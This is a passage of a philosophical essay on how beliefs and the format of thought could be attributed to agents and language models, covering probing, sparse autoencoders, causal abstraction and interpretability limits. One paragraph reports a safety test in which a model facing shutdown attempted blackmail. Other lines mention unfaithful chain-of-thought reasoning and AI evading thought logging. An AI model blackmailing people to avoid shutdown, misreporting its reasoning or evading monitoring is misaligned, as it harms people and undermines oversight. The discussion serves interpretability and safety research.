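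Knowing which concepts are active is not enough to know what a system thinks. Chalmers gives the example of an AI system that is using its concepts of killing and of human beings. Its thought might be to kill people or to spare them. Even knowing the whole proposition is not enough to know the system's attitude toward it. If a system represents that members of some group often fail to get loans, it might believe that this happens or have it as a goal.

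### What has to be inside a believer

Fodor's account is the most demanding. To believe that the key is in the drawer, our agent would need an internal sentence with that meaning, perhaps with 0.82 attached, that plays the role of a belief in its reasoning. To want the shed open, it would need another sentence that plays the role of a desire. An agent that stored only a few probabilities and miss rates would search the same places as one with these sentences, but Fodor would have to deny that the simpler agent has beliefs or argue that one of its numbers is really a sentence.

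Dennett required much less for a system to have beliefs. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he argued that a system has them if we can reliably predict what it does by assuming it has the beliefs and desires it ought to have. This works for an agent that plans with a probabilistic model. It works less well for an agent that has only memorised the rules "tidy drawer, try the coat" and "cluttered drawer, look again", because that agent does the wrong thing once the coat is at the office. Dennett could therefore count the planner as more of a believer without referring to the format of its internal representations.

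The philosopher Ned Block objected in 1981 that a machine could hold a sensible conversation of any fixed length by looking up prepared replies in an enormous table. Such a machine would fit the pattern without thinking. A defender of Dennett can reply that no such table would fit in the universe, so any real system with such wide abilities must be organised more compactly. This reply makes the example less worrying in practice, but a defender who gives it also concedes that internal organisation matters.

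Lewis posed the problem of "radical interpretation" in a 1974 reply to Donald Davidson, who had wanted to interpret people from their behaviour alone. Lewis's interpreter knows all the physical facts about a man called Karl and has to find the beliefs, desires and meanings that fit them best. These must make Karl's actions reasonable in light of his attitudes, and his attitudes reasonable in light of his evidence and training. In the shed case, the decision to search the cluttered drawer again shows only that the agent's credence in the drawer is above two-thirds, if both searches take the same effort. Lewis's method can narrow this further, since the agent's evidence supports 0.82, and attributing that credence makes the agent more reasonable than attributing 0.7. Karl's internal workings are among the physical facts, so they can help decide between interpretations, but they need not have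 any particular format.

In *Inquiry* (1984), Robert Stalnaker describes a belief state as dividing the ways the world might be into those the agent rules out and those it leaves open. The agent believes whatever is true in all the possibilities it leaves open, and we can add credences by giving some possibilities more weight. The agent needs internal states that normally vary with the facts and guide its actions, but these states don't have to be sentences. Two agents can use different variables for the same problem, such as the key's location and the artificial "match" variable, and they still have the same beliefs if they divide and weight the possibilities the same way.

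Stalnaker's account has trouble with mathematics. If the ten-thousandth digit of π is odd, it is odd in every possible world. An agent that knows the housemate used this digit to choose the hiding place would therefore believe the truth about where the key is without calculating anything. Stalnaker suggested that mathematical ignorance is about what certain words or symbols stand for, or that a person can have several belief states and fail to combine them. Both suggestions bring back some of the internal structure that the account left out. Fodor's account avoids this problem because an agent can store one sentence without storing another that follows from it.

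### Credences and utilities from preferences

Some decision theorists derive an agent's attitudes from its preferences. They use representation theorems, which state that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, they are exactly those of an expected-utility maximiser with some set of credences and utilities. One condition is that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Frank Ramsey sketched the first such theorem in 1926, and Leonard Savage and Richard Jeffrey later developed others.

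Ramsey's method works roughly as follows. Suppose the agent likes pizza most, then stew, then curry, then soup.

1. Find an event to which the agent gives a credence of one half. It might not mind whether it gets pizza on heads and soup on tails or the other way round. If it doesn't care about the coin for its own sake, it must think heads and tails equally likely.
2. Use the coin to measure utilities. Let pizza be 1 and soup 0. If the agent is indifferent between curry and a coin flip for pizza or soup, curry is 0.5. If it is indifferent between stew and a coin flip for pizza or curry, stew is 0.75.
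3. Use the utilities to measure other credences. Suppose the agent is indifferent between stew and a bet that pays pizza if the key is in the drawer and soup if it is in the coat. Its credence in the drawer is then 0.75.

The last step assumes that a meal is worth the same to the agent wherever the key is. Without this assumption, another pair of credences and utilities fits just as well:

| | First pair: credence × utility of pizza | Second pair: credence × utility of pizza |
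|---|---|---|
| Key in drawer | 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 | 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 |
| Key in coat | 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |

In the second pair, every meal is worth 1.5 times as much if the key is in the drawer and half as much if it is in the coat. Every bet then has the same expected utility under both pairs, so the preferences are identical. The first pair describes an agent that is fairly confident the key is in the drawer, while the second describes one that has no idea where the key is but enjoys its food more when the key is in the drawer. The second description is odd, but the agent's preferences don't rule it out.

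Jeffrey's theory leaves a further ambiguity, which remains even if each possibility has one fixed utility. In his theory, agents have preferences among propositions, according to how welcome it would be to learn that each is true. Suppose the key could be in the drawer, in the coat or lost:

| | Credence | Utility | Alternative credence | Alternative utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer | 0.5 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.8 |
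| Coat | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Lost | 0.25 | −2 | 0.125 | −4 |

The value of learning only that the key is not lost is the average of the first two utilities, weighted by their credences. This is 0.67 on the first pair and 0.57 on the alternative. On both pairs, this news is better than learning that the key is in the coat and worse than learning that it is in the drawer. The two pairs rank all the other combinations in the same order too. But the key is as likely to be lost as to be in the coat on the first pair, and half as likely to be lost as to be in the coat on the alternative. This ambiguity goes away only if the agent's utilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit.

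Representation theorems fit the view that credences and utilities describe the whole agent, because they assume nothing about its internal workings. They also show that preferences alone don't establish that the agent really has a credence of 0.75. An interpreter needs something more, such as evidence about the agent's internal states or Lewis's requirement that attitudes be reasonable.

### Whether a network can store separate beliefs

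In 1990, William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued that common sense commits us to treating beliefs as separate states with meanings, each of which can cause an action by itself. They called this assumption propositional modularity. For example, a woman might want to send some email and to talk to her research assistant, and believe that she can do both at her office, but go there on a given day for only one of these reasons. This is possible only if her belief about the email can cause the trip without help from her belief about the assistant.

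Ramsey, Stich and Garon tested whether networks have separate beliefs that can each cause an output. They trained a small network to classify sixteen statements, such as "dogs have fur", as true or false, and then trained a second network on the same statements and one more, "fish have eggs". Although the second network had only one more belief, its connections differed from the first network's throughout. Every connection helped to classify many statements, so no part of either network was the belief that dogs have fur, and it made no sense to ask whether that belief in particular had caused an output. The researchers concluded that if human memory works this way, people have no beliefs in the ordinary sense.

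Dennett's account avoids the conclusion, because a network without separate parts can still behave as a believer would. But anyone who relies on it has to explain what makes it true that the woman went to send email. We could say that she would have gone even if the assistant had been away, but this doesn't help if either reason alone would have been enough.

Another reply is that beliefs can be found in a network's activity. The connections store everything together, but the network may have a distinct pattern of activity when it processes "dogs have fur", and this pattern can have effects. Ramsey, Stich and Garon anticipated this reply and objected that beliefs last for years while activity soon passes. The distinction between occurrent and dispositional attitudes partly answers their objection. The passing pattern could be a judgement, and the lasting belief could be the network's disposition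 to produce it. Andy Clark and others added that the patterns in different networks may form similar groups even if the individual connections have nothing in common.

Larger networks provide some evidence of separate storage. Chalmers describes an experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who gave a language model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in" and disrupted its activity for the tower's name, so that it no longer answered "Paris". They then restored the original activity in one place at a time. Apart from the activity just before the output, restoring activity in a middle layer did the most to bring back the answer. They made the edit described earlier by changing the parameters in that layer. The model then placed the tower in Rome in its output about the tower, but not in its output about Rome. The stored item is more separate than Ramsey, Stich and Garon would lead us to expect, but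 narrower than a person's belief about where the tower is.

### Thought logging

Chalmers proposes a research programme that he calls propositional interpretability, which would explain what AI systems do in terms of their propositional attitudes. Its central challenge is to build the thought-logging system mentioned earlier. The inputs would be a network's structure, parameters, activity and history, along with relevant facts about its environment. For the agent with the shed key, part of the log might look like this:

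- Goal: the shed is open.
- Judgement, with credence 0.82: the key is in the drawer.
- Intention: search the drawer again.

A complete list of a system's attitudes would never end, because anyone who believes that the key is in the drawer is also disposed to believe that it is in the drawer or on the moon. The log could include only occurrent attitudes or only the most important ones, or people could query it about particular attitudes. Chalmers also wants it to record reasons, such as a link from the judgement that the key is in the drawer to the intention to search there.

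To decide which entries are correct, the builders would need a theory of what internal states represent. Chalmers identifies two principles that most such theories use. Under the information principle, a state represents whatever it correlates with in the right conditions. Under the use principle, it represents whatever it leads the system to deal with. The information principle works well for perception but badly for abstract concepts such as democracy. The use principle works better for those concepts but often allows several interpretations.

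Existing methods each produce part of a log. Belinda Li and colleagues trained probes on a network given text about a tiny world, and could recover facts such as that the chest contained the key. This approach normally needs a separate probe for every proposition. Jiahai Feng and colleagues reduced the work by training one probe for names, another for countries and a third for which name goes with which country. Together these could recover the proposition that Greg lives in Italy. But researchers can train a probe only if they already know which propositions are true, and it is hard to see how to extend probing from beliefs to goals.

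Sparse autoencoders don't need a list of propositions in advance. Researchers at Anthropic trained one with 34 million units on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, and only about 100 units were active at a time. Just under half of the units seemed to have an interpretation, though the interpretations came from Claude itself. Most of these units would supply entries for concepts, not propositions. Some may not even stand for concepts. One unit was active when the model was being sycophantic, but a person can be sycophantic without thinking about sycophancy or even having the concept.

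A chain of thought, the reasoning that some language models write out before they answer, already consists of sentences and may mention goals and probabilities. It could serve as a thought log if it were accurate. But experiments have found that these texts often give false reasons for a model's answer, and the texts probably also leave out important attitudes. If a system reaches its answers without written reasoning, a chain of thought requested afterwards has no special connection to how it reached them.

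One objection to Chalmers's programme is that AI systems have no minds and therefore no beliefs. He replies that we can define generalised attitudes that don't require a mind. Even a thermostat has them, since it represents the current temperature and has a target temperature. This reply makes the programme easier to defend, but it also means we can infer less about the format of a system's thoughts from a log of its attitudes, because a thermostat has such attitudes even though its state has no parts that it could recombine into other thoughts.

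Another objection is that the algorithm already explains everything a network does. Chalmers agrees that an algorithmic explanation may predict better, but people may be unable to follow it, and it would not give the system's reasons or show what different systems have in common. Some philosophers, including Patricia and Paul Churchland, think that belief and desire are crude categories that science should replace. Chalmers thinks we may have to refine them, but doubts we could explain people or AI systems without something like models and goals.

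Another problem for thought logging is that, on a popular view, beliefs depend partly on the environment. On this view, a thought is about water only if the thinker has the right connection to actual water, so someone with the same internal states on a planet with a different but similar liquid would have different beliefs. A log could include facts about the environment, or it could describe the content in terms that don't depend on them, such as "the clear liquid around here". Chalmers also accepts that a sophisticated AI system could find ways to evade thought logging, and he defends logging only as one useful tool for safety.

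### Looking for beliefs with probes

Belief is the attitude that researchers have tried hardest to find inside language models. Herrmann and Levinstein argue in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) that the usual ways of measuring belief don't suit these models. An economist can pay people for accurate forecasts, but a language model can't receive the money and may not care about it. Herrmann and Levinstein also thought that the models' behaviour was too limited to reveal stable preferences, though this reason is weaker now that developers use models as agents in long tasks. Researchers can, however, inspect and change a model's internal states in ways that are impossible with people.

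Levinstein and Herrmann propose that a representation is belief-like to the extent that it meets four requirements. The first is accuracy: the beliefs a probe reads off should mostly be true on subjects the model ought to know about. Accuracy alone can mislead, because a probe may be detecting some other property, such as being easy to verify online, that goes along with truth on the settled questions that make good tests. In earlier work, they examined probes that had done very well on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France". After the researchers added statements containing "not", the probes' accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

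The second requirement is coherence. The model should have the same credence in "the cup is to the right of the dog" as in "the dog is to the left of the cup", and the method should also work for statements joined with "and". Researchers can check this without knowing any of the answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model's credences in "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. Coherence is also too weak by itself, because a representation of what most Westerners believe could pass the same tests.

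The third requirement, uniformity, is that one way of reading the representation should work for statements about cities, numbers and every other subject. The fourth is that the model should use the representation to produce its output. In one of their hypothetical examples, a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. We could change its representation so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" registers as false. If the model then recommends a newspaper as cover instead, we have evidence that it was using the representation as a belief.

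These are requirements for a representation with a particular format. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that many accounts of belief don't require internal representations, and they defend uniformity mainly because it makes beliefs easier to find. A model that tracked the truth about cities in one way and about numbers in another would fail the uniformity requirement, but Dennett or Lewis could still count it as a believer.

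Later studies have clarified why probes fail on "not". In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes classified simple affirmative statements almost perfectly from a model's fourth layer onward. Between the fourth and tenth layers, they got negated statements almost exactly backwards, but in the middle layers they handled both kinds. The early layers may represent only that "Paris" and "France" go together, while later layers represent whether the whole statement is true. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports preliminary evidence that probes can find a consistent representation of truth only in more capable models.

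A representation can also be uniform across subjects without being the one the model uses. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that some directions in a model's activity separate truth from falsehood across many subjects, while others work only within one. The narrow directions were better for changing the model's output. One explanation the paper offers is that a general direction is a mixture of narrow ones, and only the narrow ones affect what the model does. If so, the representation most convenient for researchers to read does not play the role of belief in the model.

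In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026), the measured credences were seldom exactly coherent, but modest adjustments usually made them so. People's credences aren't perfectly coherent either, so this seems close enough for the word "credence" to be useful. What the probes measure is less certain. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that truth probes may track how likely or coherent a statement sounds rather than whether the model believes it.

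Under Lewis's approach, a system's beliefs should fit its evidence, and an experiment on implanted beliefs raises the question of whether a language model's do. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that a Llama model rated the documents in many sets as very likely machine-written, yet still updated its beliefs when researchers trained it on them. A careful reader might give such documents little weight, though machine-written documents can be accurate. A model may also be able to recognise machine-written documents when asked, but not use that ability during training.

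### Representations that a model can put into words

Truth probes test for one attitude that researchers choose in advance. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, started instead from what a model is ready to put into words. They took the idea from global workspace theory in neuroscience. In that theory, many specialised processes in the brain work without our awareness, and information becomes conscious when it is available to all of them at once. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether language models have experiences.

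Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in a model's activity at one layer would affect its chance of producing each word, immediately or later in the text. They averaged these effects over a thousand texts so that the result would reflect what the activity prepares the model to say in general, rather than in one particular text. This gives a direction in the activity for each word in the model's vocabulary. Researchers can use these directions to list the words most strongly present, or to swap one word for another and see what changes.

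Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "the number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The lens showed "spider" at the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the answer changed to 6. Across 50 questions with one unstated step, such swaps produced the expected answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% of the time in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The word directions account for little of the activity, making up only 6–7% of the variation in the model's representation of a concept in one test. But when the researchers swapped this part for another concept's, the new concept was among the model's five most likely outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

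Another experiment bears on Ramsey, Stich and Garon's question about causes. Claude read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activity. Claude then answered that the language was French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens at similar rates in all of these tasks, so the representation was present each time but caused only some of the outputs. Propositional modularity says this can happen with beliefs. The information that kept the model writing in Spanish must have been elsewhere.

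The same information can also appear in the lens when a task requires it. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, its line breaks showed that it was tracking line length, but no number appeared in the lens. When it was asked how many characters a line contained, numbers appeared, and swapping them changed its answer from 46 to 65. This resembles the difference between knowing how to do something and having an occurrent judgement that one can state and reason from.

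In one safety test, a model acting as an email assistant learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens. After the researchers removed the directions for these words, the model said the situation was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none. Something in the model evidently played part of the role of a belief that the situation was not real. In most runs the model still refused on ethical grounds, so this belief was not the only reason for its good behaviour.

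The lens selects directions for their effect on words, so they affect what the model reports, as expected. Their effect on unstated reasoning is more informative because the method did not guarantee it. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, the cognitive neuroscientists who developed the workspace theory that inspired much of the work, assess it in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They see close parallels with the human workspace but also important differences, including the absence of a body and of lasting memories of events. They also note that activity along the word directions is "spiky", as they would expect if a continuous system were imitating discrete symbols, and suggest exploring this further. In the same collection, Neel Nanda replicates some of the findings on a model with publicly available parameters.

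As a thought logger, the lens is limited to concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary. Some of its lists make no sense to human readers, and it misses whatever the model does automatically. It doesn't show how the concepts fit together or what attitude the model has towards them. When the researchers told a model to ignore a concept, the concept appeared in the lens more often than when they gave no instruction, though less often than when they told the model to think about it. A word in the lens can therefore stand for something the model is trying to ignore. If the lens showed "key", "drawer" and "coat" for the agent with the shed key, the agent might believe that the key is in the drawer, it might have just ruled out the drawer, or it might want to move the key from the coat to the drawer.

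## Why the same data can fit several structures

A list of active words such as "key", "drawer" and "coat" fits several different thoughts. Theories about the format of thought have the same problem on a larger scale, because two theories that build thoughts from different constituents can both fit everything an experiment records. Statisticians call a model identifiable if enough data would pick out a single set of values for its parameters. We can likewise ask whether enough data would pick out a single theory of thought, first when the data are an agent's behaviour and then when they include everything that happens inside it.

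### Changing the representation and the process together

In the 1970s, psychologists disagreed about whether people who imagine a scene use something like a picture or something like a set of sentences. John Anderson argued in 1978 that behaviour alone could not settle this. An experimenter observes only the combined result of a representation and the processes that use it. If we change the representation, we can change the processes so that the result stays the same.

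Suppose a key hangs on one of eight hooks, numbered 0 to 7, and an agent keeps track of it while a housemate moves it to the right, one hook at a time. On one theory, the agent has an inner map, a row of eight cells with a mark in one of them, and it shifts the mark by one cell for each move. On a rival theory, it has a binary numeral with three digits. Let T be the process of shifting the mark, f the translation from maps to numerals, and f⁻¹ the translation back. We can then give the rival theory this process:

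new numeral = f(T(f⁻¹(old numeral)))

The agent turns the numeral into a map, shifts the mark and turns the result back into a numeral. If the key moves twice, the translation back into a numeral after the first move and the translation into a map before the second cancel out. The two theories therefore predict the same answer to any question we ask the agent about the key, however many times it moves.

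The construction works only if f never gives two maps the same numeral. An agent limited to two-digit numerals could distinguish only four hooks, so it would sometimes answer wrongly. Behaviour can therefore show which distinctions a mind keeps without showing how it represents them.

Critics, including Frederick Hayes-Roth and Zenon Pylyshyn in 1979, replied that theories should also predict how much time and effort a task takes. If the agent adds 1 to its numeral and changes one digit at a time, the step from hook 3 (011) to hook 4 (100) should take longer than the step from hook 4 to hook 5 (101), whereas on the map theory both steps should take equally long. The theories also predict different mistakes. A slip on the map would probably move the mark to a neighbouring cell, while one wrong digit could put the key four hooks away. Memory limits could also help distinguish the theories,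 since a thousand hooks would require a thousand cells but only ten digits.

A defender of the numeral theory could match the map theory's timing by adding a pause to every short step, but the pause would have no purpose except to fit the data. The version with translations is also implausible, because an agent that turns its numeral into a map before every step has a map. These objections narrow the choice a good deal, but they depend on assumptions about which operations are quick for the agent. If it can change all three digits at once, the times no longer distinguish the theories. Anderson concluded that only decisive physiological data could show whether a representation was pictorial or sentence-like.

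### Seeing the memory without the concepts

Even complete physiological data might not be enough to identify the structures that thought uses. In 2024, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (tsvibt) posed a puzzle about this, which he called a koan. Explorers find a working computer in the ruins of an alien civilisation. They can see which memory cells hold a charge at each moment, and the patterns are complex but orderly. How could they discover what data structures the computer uses if nobody on Earth has invented anything similar?

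A hash table, a common data structure, shows the difficulty. It calculates where to store an item from the item's name, so a program can find it again without searching the whole memory. Suppose a table has eight cells, numbered 0 to 7, and the program turns each name into a number, divides by eight and uses the remainder as the cell number. If the numbers for the key, the glasses and the umbrella are 19, 27 and 12, the remainders are 3, 3 and 4. When a cell is full, the program tries the next one. If it stores the items in this order, the key goes into cell 3, the glasses into cell 4 and the umbrella into cell 5. If it stores the umbrella first, then the key and then the glasses, the umbrella goes into cell 4 and the glasses into cell 5.

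Someone who had never heard of hashing could record all this and learn to predict some of it. But neighbouring cells would contain unrelated items, and cell 4 would stand for the glasses on one day and the umbrella on another. If the program deleted the key, it would leave a special mark in cell 3 instead of emptying the cell. A search for the glasses starts at cell 3 and would stop there if the cell were empty, so the mark lets the search continue and find them. An observer who didn't know about such searches would take the mark for a useless leftover.

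Benson-Tilsen advises the explorers to try designing computers and data structures themselves, because this would give them the ideas they lack. In the discussion under the puzzle, he compares most evidence about minds to a compiled computer program. The compiled instructions give some access to the concepts in the original program, but much of their structure comes from the compiler.

Steven Byrnes, who writes about how brain-like AI might work, replied that patterns in the data can help long before anyone has the right theory. Naturalists before Darwin misunderstood why species and life cycles existed, but these concepts condensed many observations into fewer things for him to explain. Benson-Tilsen agreed that some data help but maintained that progress depends mainly on how people construct new ideas. On either view, people would still need hypotheses even if they had complete access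 to a mind's hardware. If thought has a format that nobody has conceived of, comparing programs, world models and formulas won't reveal it, and one of them may appear to fit anyway.

### When a network carries out an algorithm

Researchers who do have a hypothesis about a network's algorithm often test it using causal abstraction. They describe the algorithm as a set of variables, with rules for calculating each one from earlier ones. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if the network's internal states can be mapped to values of these variables so that interventions on either have matching results. Changing the network's state and letting it run on must give the same answer as making the corresponding change to a variable in the algorithm.

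Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, apply the test to language models that have to complete a sentence about two people. For example, Juana and Kristi find a mango, and then Kristi gives it to someone, so the right continuation is "Juana". In the proposed algorithm, an inner variable records whether the giver is the first or the second person named, and the output is the other person. Researchers also run the model on a sentence in which the first person named is the giver, and copy the activity that supposedly carries the variable from that run into the mango run. The algorithm now gives "Kristi", and the researchers check whether the model does too. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of these swaps in which the model and the algorithm agree.

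A variable may not have its own neurons, so researchers apply a reversible function, called an alignment map, to a layer's activity. They assign parts of the result to the variables, swap those parts and reverse the function. The simplest map leaves the activity unchanged, which assumes that each variable has its own neurons. A linear map can rotate the activity, so each variable can have its own set of directions instead. The definition of causal abstraction allows far more complicated maps.

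### Any algorithm in any network

Sutter and colleagues proved that if the alignment map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that performs the task. The proof covers interventions that copy values from other runs, and it makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as all finite texts can.
- Every layer has a different state for each input.
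- At every layer, for each possible output, there is some state that leads to it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network gives the right answers.

Most of these assumptions are realistic. Sutter and colleagues show that the second almost certainly holds for a transformer before training, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, but existing language models seem able to produce every output.

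A staircase lamp is on when its two switches match. One algorithm for predicting the lamp has a variable for the position of each switch and checks whether they are the same. Another has a variable for "both up" and a variable for "both down", and answers "on" if either is true. If a network predicts the lamp correctly and one of its layers has a different state for each of the four settings of the switches, a flexible map can match that layer to the variables of either algorithm.

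To fit the first algorithm, we label each state with the two positions. Swapping one position then gives the label of another of the four states, and the network gives the answer we want from that state. To fit the second algorithm, we relabel the same states. A swap can now produce the label "both up and both down", which describes no possible setting. The algorithm's answer for this label is "on", so we can attach the label to an unused state from which the network also answers "on". Because we already know what the network will do from each state, we can choose labels that make both algorithms pass every test.

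Sutter and colleagues then tested whether ordinary training could find such maps. In one experiment, small three-layer networks received two pairs of short lists of numbers and had to answer yes if both pairs matched or neither did. After training, the networks were over 99% accurate. With linear maps, an algorithm that first checks each pair fitted the first two layers much better than the third, as if the network had used the two results early and no longer kept them separately. With non-linear maps, the algorithm fitted all three layers almost perfectly, so this apparent finding disappeared. The most complex map even reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random parameters, where guessing would give about 50%.

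The language-model experiments used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the models with at least 160 million learned the task about the two people, but non-linear maps fitted the algorithm to models of every size. The fit was perfect when the parameters were still random, and worse after training for the two smallest models. The largest model began to succeed at the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map fitted the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage. The theorem doesn't cover models that fail the task, because it assumes that the network gives the right answers. If a model can't do the task and a map makes it give the algorithm's answers, much of the ability must come from the map.

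For one algorithm, which copies the first list and works out everything else in a single step, accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think their maps were too small, since further experiments suggested that the network's states did contain the first list. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but training may not find it.

### Several explanations of one small network

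The problem has other sources besides powerful maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could list and check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

Researchers usually explain a network's behaviour in one of two ways, and Méloux and colleagues tried both. They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour by themselves, and then asked what the neurons in each circuit computed. They found many circuits that made no errors, and the neurons in any one circuit could be read as logic gates in several consistent ways. For the second approach, they started with two algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that carried the algorithms' variables. Both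 algorithms passed every intervention test, each at more than one location in the network.

Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they explain the same behaviour with the same kind of simplification but differ in the algorithm or its location in the network. A difference in location seems less serious, because a network could do the same calculation twice, making both explanations right. A difference in algorithm is harder to dismiss. For example, "exclusive or" can be calculated as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", which have different intermediate steps. With two inputs there are only four cases to test, so it isn't surprising that several algorithms fit. A richer task would allow more tests, but it would also have more possible algorithms, and researchers have no systematic method for choosing which ones to try.

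Someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not mind several explanations, as long as each one works. Méloux and colleagues discuss this option, along with stricter criteria and combining complementary kinds of evidence. Accepting several explanations isn't an option for a theory of format, because such a theory specifies which constituents thoughts have.

### What would justify one explanation over another

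One remedy is to allow only simple maps. In the largest Pythia model, linear maps became more accurate during training as the model's own performance improved, which is what we would expect if they were detecting something the model had learned. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they cannot formally justify the inference. The linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model.

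Researchers who allow only linear maps need evidence that the network encodes its variables linearly. There is no general reason to expect this, since networks compute non-linear functions, and several studies have found features encoded in other ways. When a linear map fails, the network might lack the variable or encode it non-linearly, or the researchers might have chosen the wrong variable. Linear probes seemed inadequate for the Othello network until researchers tested whether each piece belonged to the player about to move.

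Another remedy is to fit the map on some interventions and test it on different ones. The maps in the experiments with two people worked on new sentences but failed when all the names were new. A map that captured a general variable for who was giving should have worked with any names, so this test is good evidence against the non-linear maps. But researchers still have to decide how different the test cases should be, because a real mechanism may work only in familiar cases, as McCoy and colleagues suggested, and would then fail a very demanding test. Their own evidence for roles and fillers is less vulnerable to the objection about flexible maps, since most of their approximations worked for pairs they had left out of the fitting.

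We could also count the length of the map as part of the explanation. Suppose one algorithm takes 50 symbols to write but needs a map of 10,000 symbols, and another takes 300 but needs a map of only 500. The totals are 10,050 and 800, so we should prefer the second, even though the first algorithm is simpler. Moving complexity from the algorithm into the map would no longer make an explanation look simpler. But the totals depend on the language we use, and the first would be smaller in a language with a short name for the complicated map. The length of an interpreter from one language to the other limits such disagreements, but that limit may be larger than the difference between two explanations of a single task. We would also need a reason to think that training or evolution favours structures with short descriptions.

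Sutter and colleagues conclude that researchers must choose among such restrictions case by case. Combining several would be more convincing than using one. If a linear map fitted on one set of names worked on completely different names, and the same procedure failed on an untrained network, it would be hard to argue that the variable was an artefact of the map. Another algorithm might still pass the same tests, so each test is more useful if it compares specific alternatives instead of only checking the preferred one.

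### Whether thinking has a finite theory

Everything so far assumes that a mind has a definite structure to find. In the essay *An Advent of Thought* (2025), Kaarel, who writes about agent foundations, argues that nobody will ever have a finite, definitive theory of thinking, because minds keep changing how they think. He typically gives his claims a probability of at least 0.85, but says he is uneasy about many of them.

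Kaarel calls a project infinite if, after any finite amount of progress, more of what matters remains to be done than has been done. His main example is mathematics, though he offers only limited argument that it is infinite. He reasons that the question of how to do mathematics must then be infinite too, because getting better at mathematics partly consists of acquiring new tools for thought, such as the concept of a vector space. The broader question of how to think includes that question, so it is also infinite. He expects no final formula for thinking, just as no theorem completes mathematics, but he thinks both are worth studying. In another discussion, writing as kaarelh, he adds that there is probably no limit to how well a mind could exercise any rich thinking skill.

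One objection is that human thinking, as it exists now, must be finite. Kaarel agrees that humanity probably has a finite specification, but he distinguishes specifying something from understanding it. Anyone can specify a cube, but far fewer people know that its 24 rotations correspond exactly to the 24 ways of rearranging its four long diagonals. The gap is wider for human thinking because it keeps reworking itself. People invented the words and mathematical concepts they think with, and they continue to invent more.

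Kaarel also considers a system that only has to fill in the content of a fixed structure, such as axioms and a simple deduction rule. He thinks such a system would either achieve very little without an absurd amount of computation or develop ways of thinking that its designers didn't understand. The designers would be like someone who knows the laws of physics and the initial state of a universe but doesn't understand the life that arises in it.

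Byrnes disagreed in the comments. He argued that a finite and understandable learning algorithm can find every concept and strategy there is to learn, even if there are endlessly many. He thinks the genome builds such an algorithm into the human brain. He doesn't claim that one choice of settings for the algorithm is best. For example, if a learner has seen A, B and C in that order only twice, whether it should expect C the next time it sees A and B depends on how regular its surroundings are. But he doesn't think these settings matter much. If better settings had let the game-playing program AlphaZero reach the same level after 20 million practice games instead of 40 million, its developers would have saved only about 12 hours.

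Kaarel replied that speed matters more than this suggests. A program that tries every possible string of symbols will eventually prove every provable theorem, but nobody would call it generally intelligent. He also pointed out that people learn much of what they know through language, which a newborn doesn't have. He suspects that knowing a newborn's learning algorithm would be more like knowing the laws of physics than like understanding how people make discoveries. Another commenter complained that nobody has written the algorithm down, and added that a learner can't confirm a hypothesis it can't form, so no amount of evidence would lead a chimpanzee to general relativity.

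The disagreement is partly about what a theory is for. Kaarel accepts that building an artificial version of a newborn's mind is a finite problem, and that knowing the newborn's learning algorithm might be enough to solve it. Byrnes, in his earlier post *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety series just finished*, says that understanding the brain well enough to build something like it is far easier than understanding it completely. He compares the easier task to training an image-recognition network, which people can do without knowing how the network recognises a dog.

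Byrnes would therefore make the learning algorithm the main object of a theory. Kaarel would study particular structures of thought, the way mathematicians study particular mathematical structures, without expecting to run out of them. DreamCoder is a small example of why both might be useful. Its procedure for building a library is short and fixed, but someone who knew only the procedure would not know how DreamCoder ends up sorting a list. To find out, they would have to run it and study the resulting library. Unlike DreamCoder, people also learn new ways to learn, such as reading and taking notes. Byrnes can treat these as more products of the original algorithm, while for Kaarel they are part of what a theory of learning has to explain.

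If Byrnes is right, there could be a general answer to which formats a human mind can build. On Kaarel's view, a claim about format applies to a particular mind at a particular stage. For example, someone who learns Arabic numerals after using only Roman ones gains a format that makes multiplication much easier. Researchers could find out which format that person uses today, but the answer might change after another year of school.

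## Tests that separate the candidates

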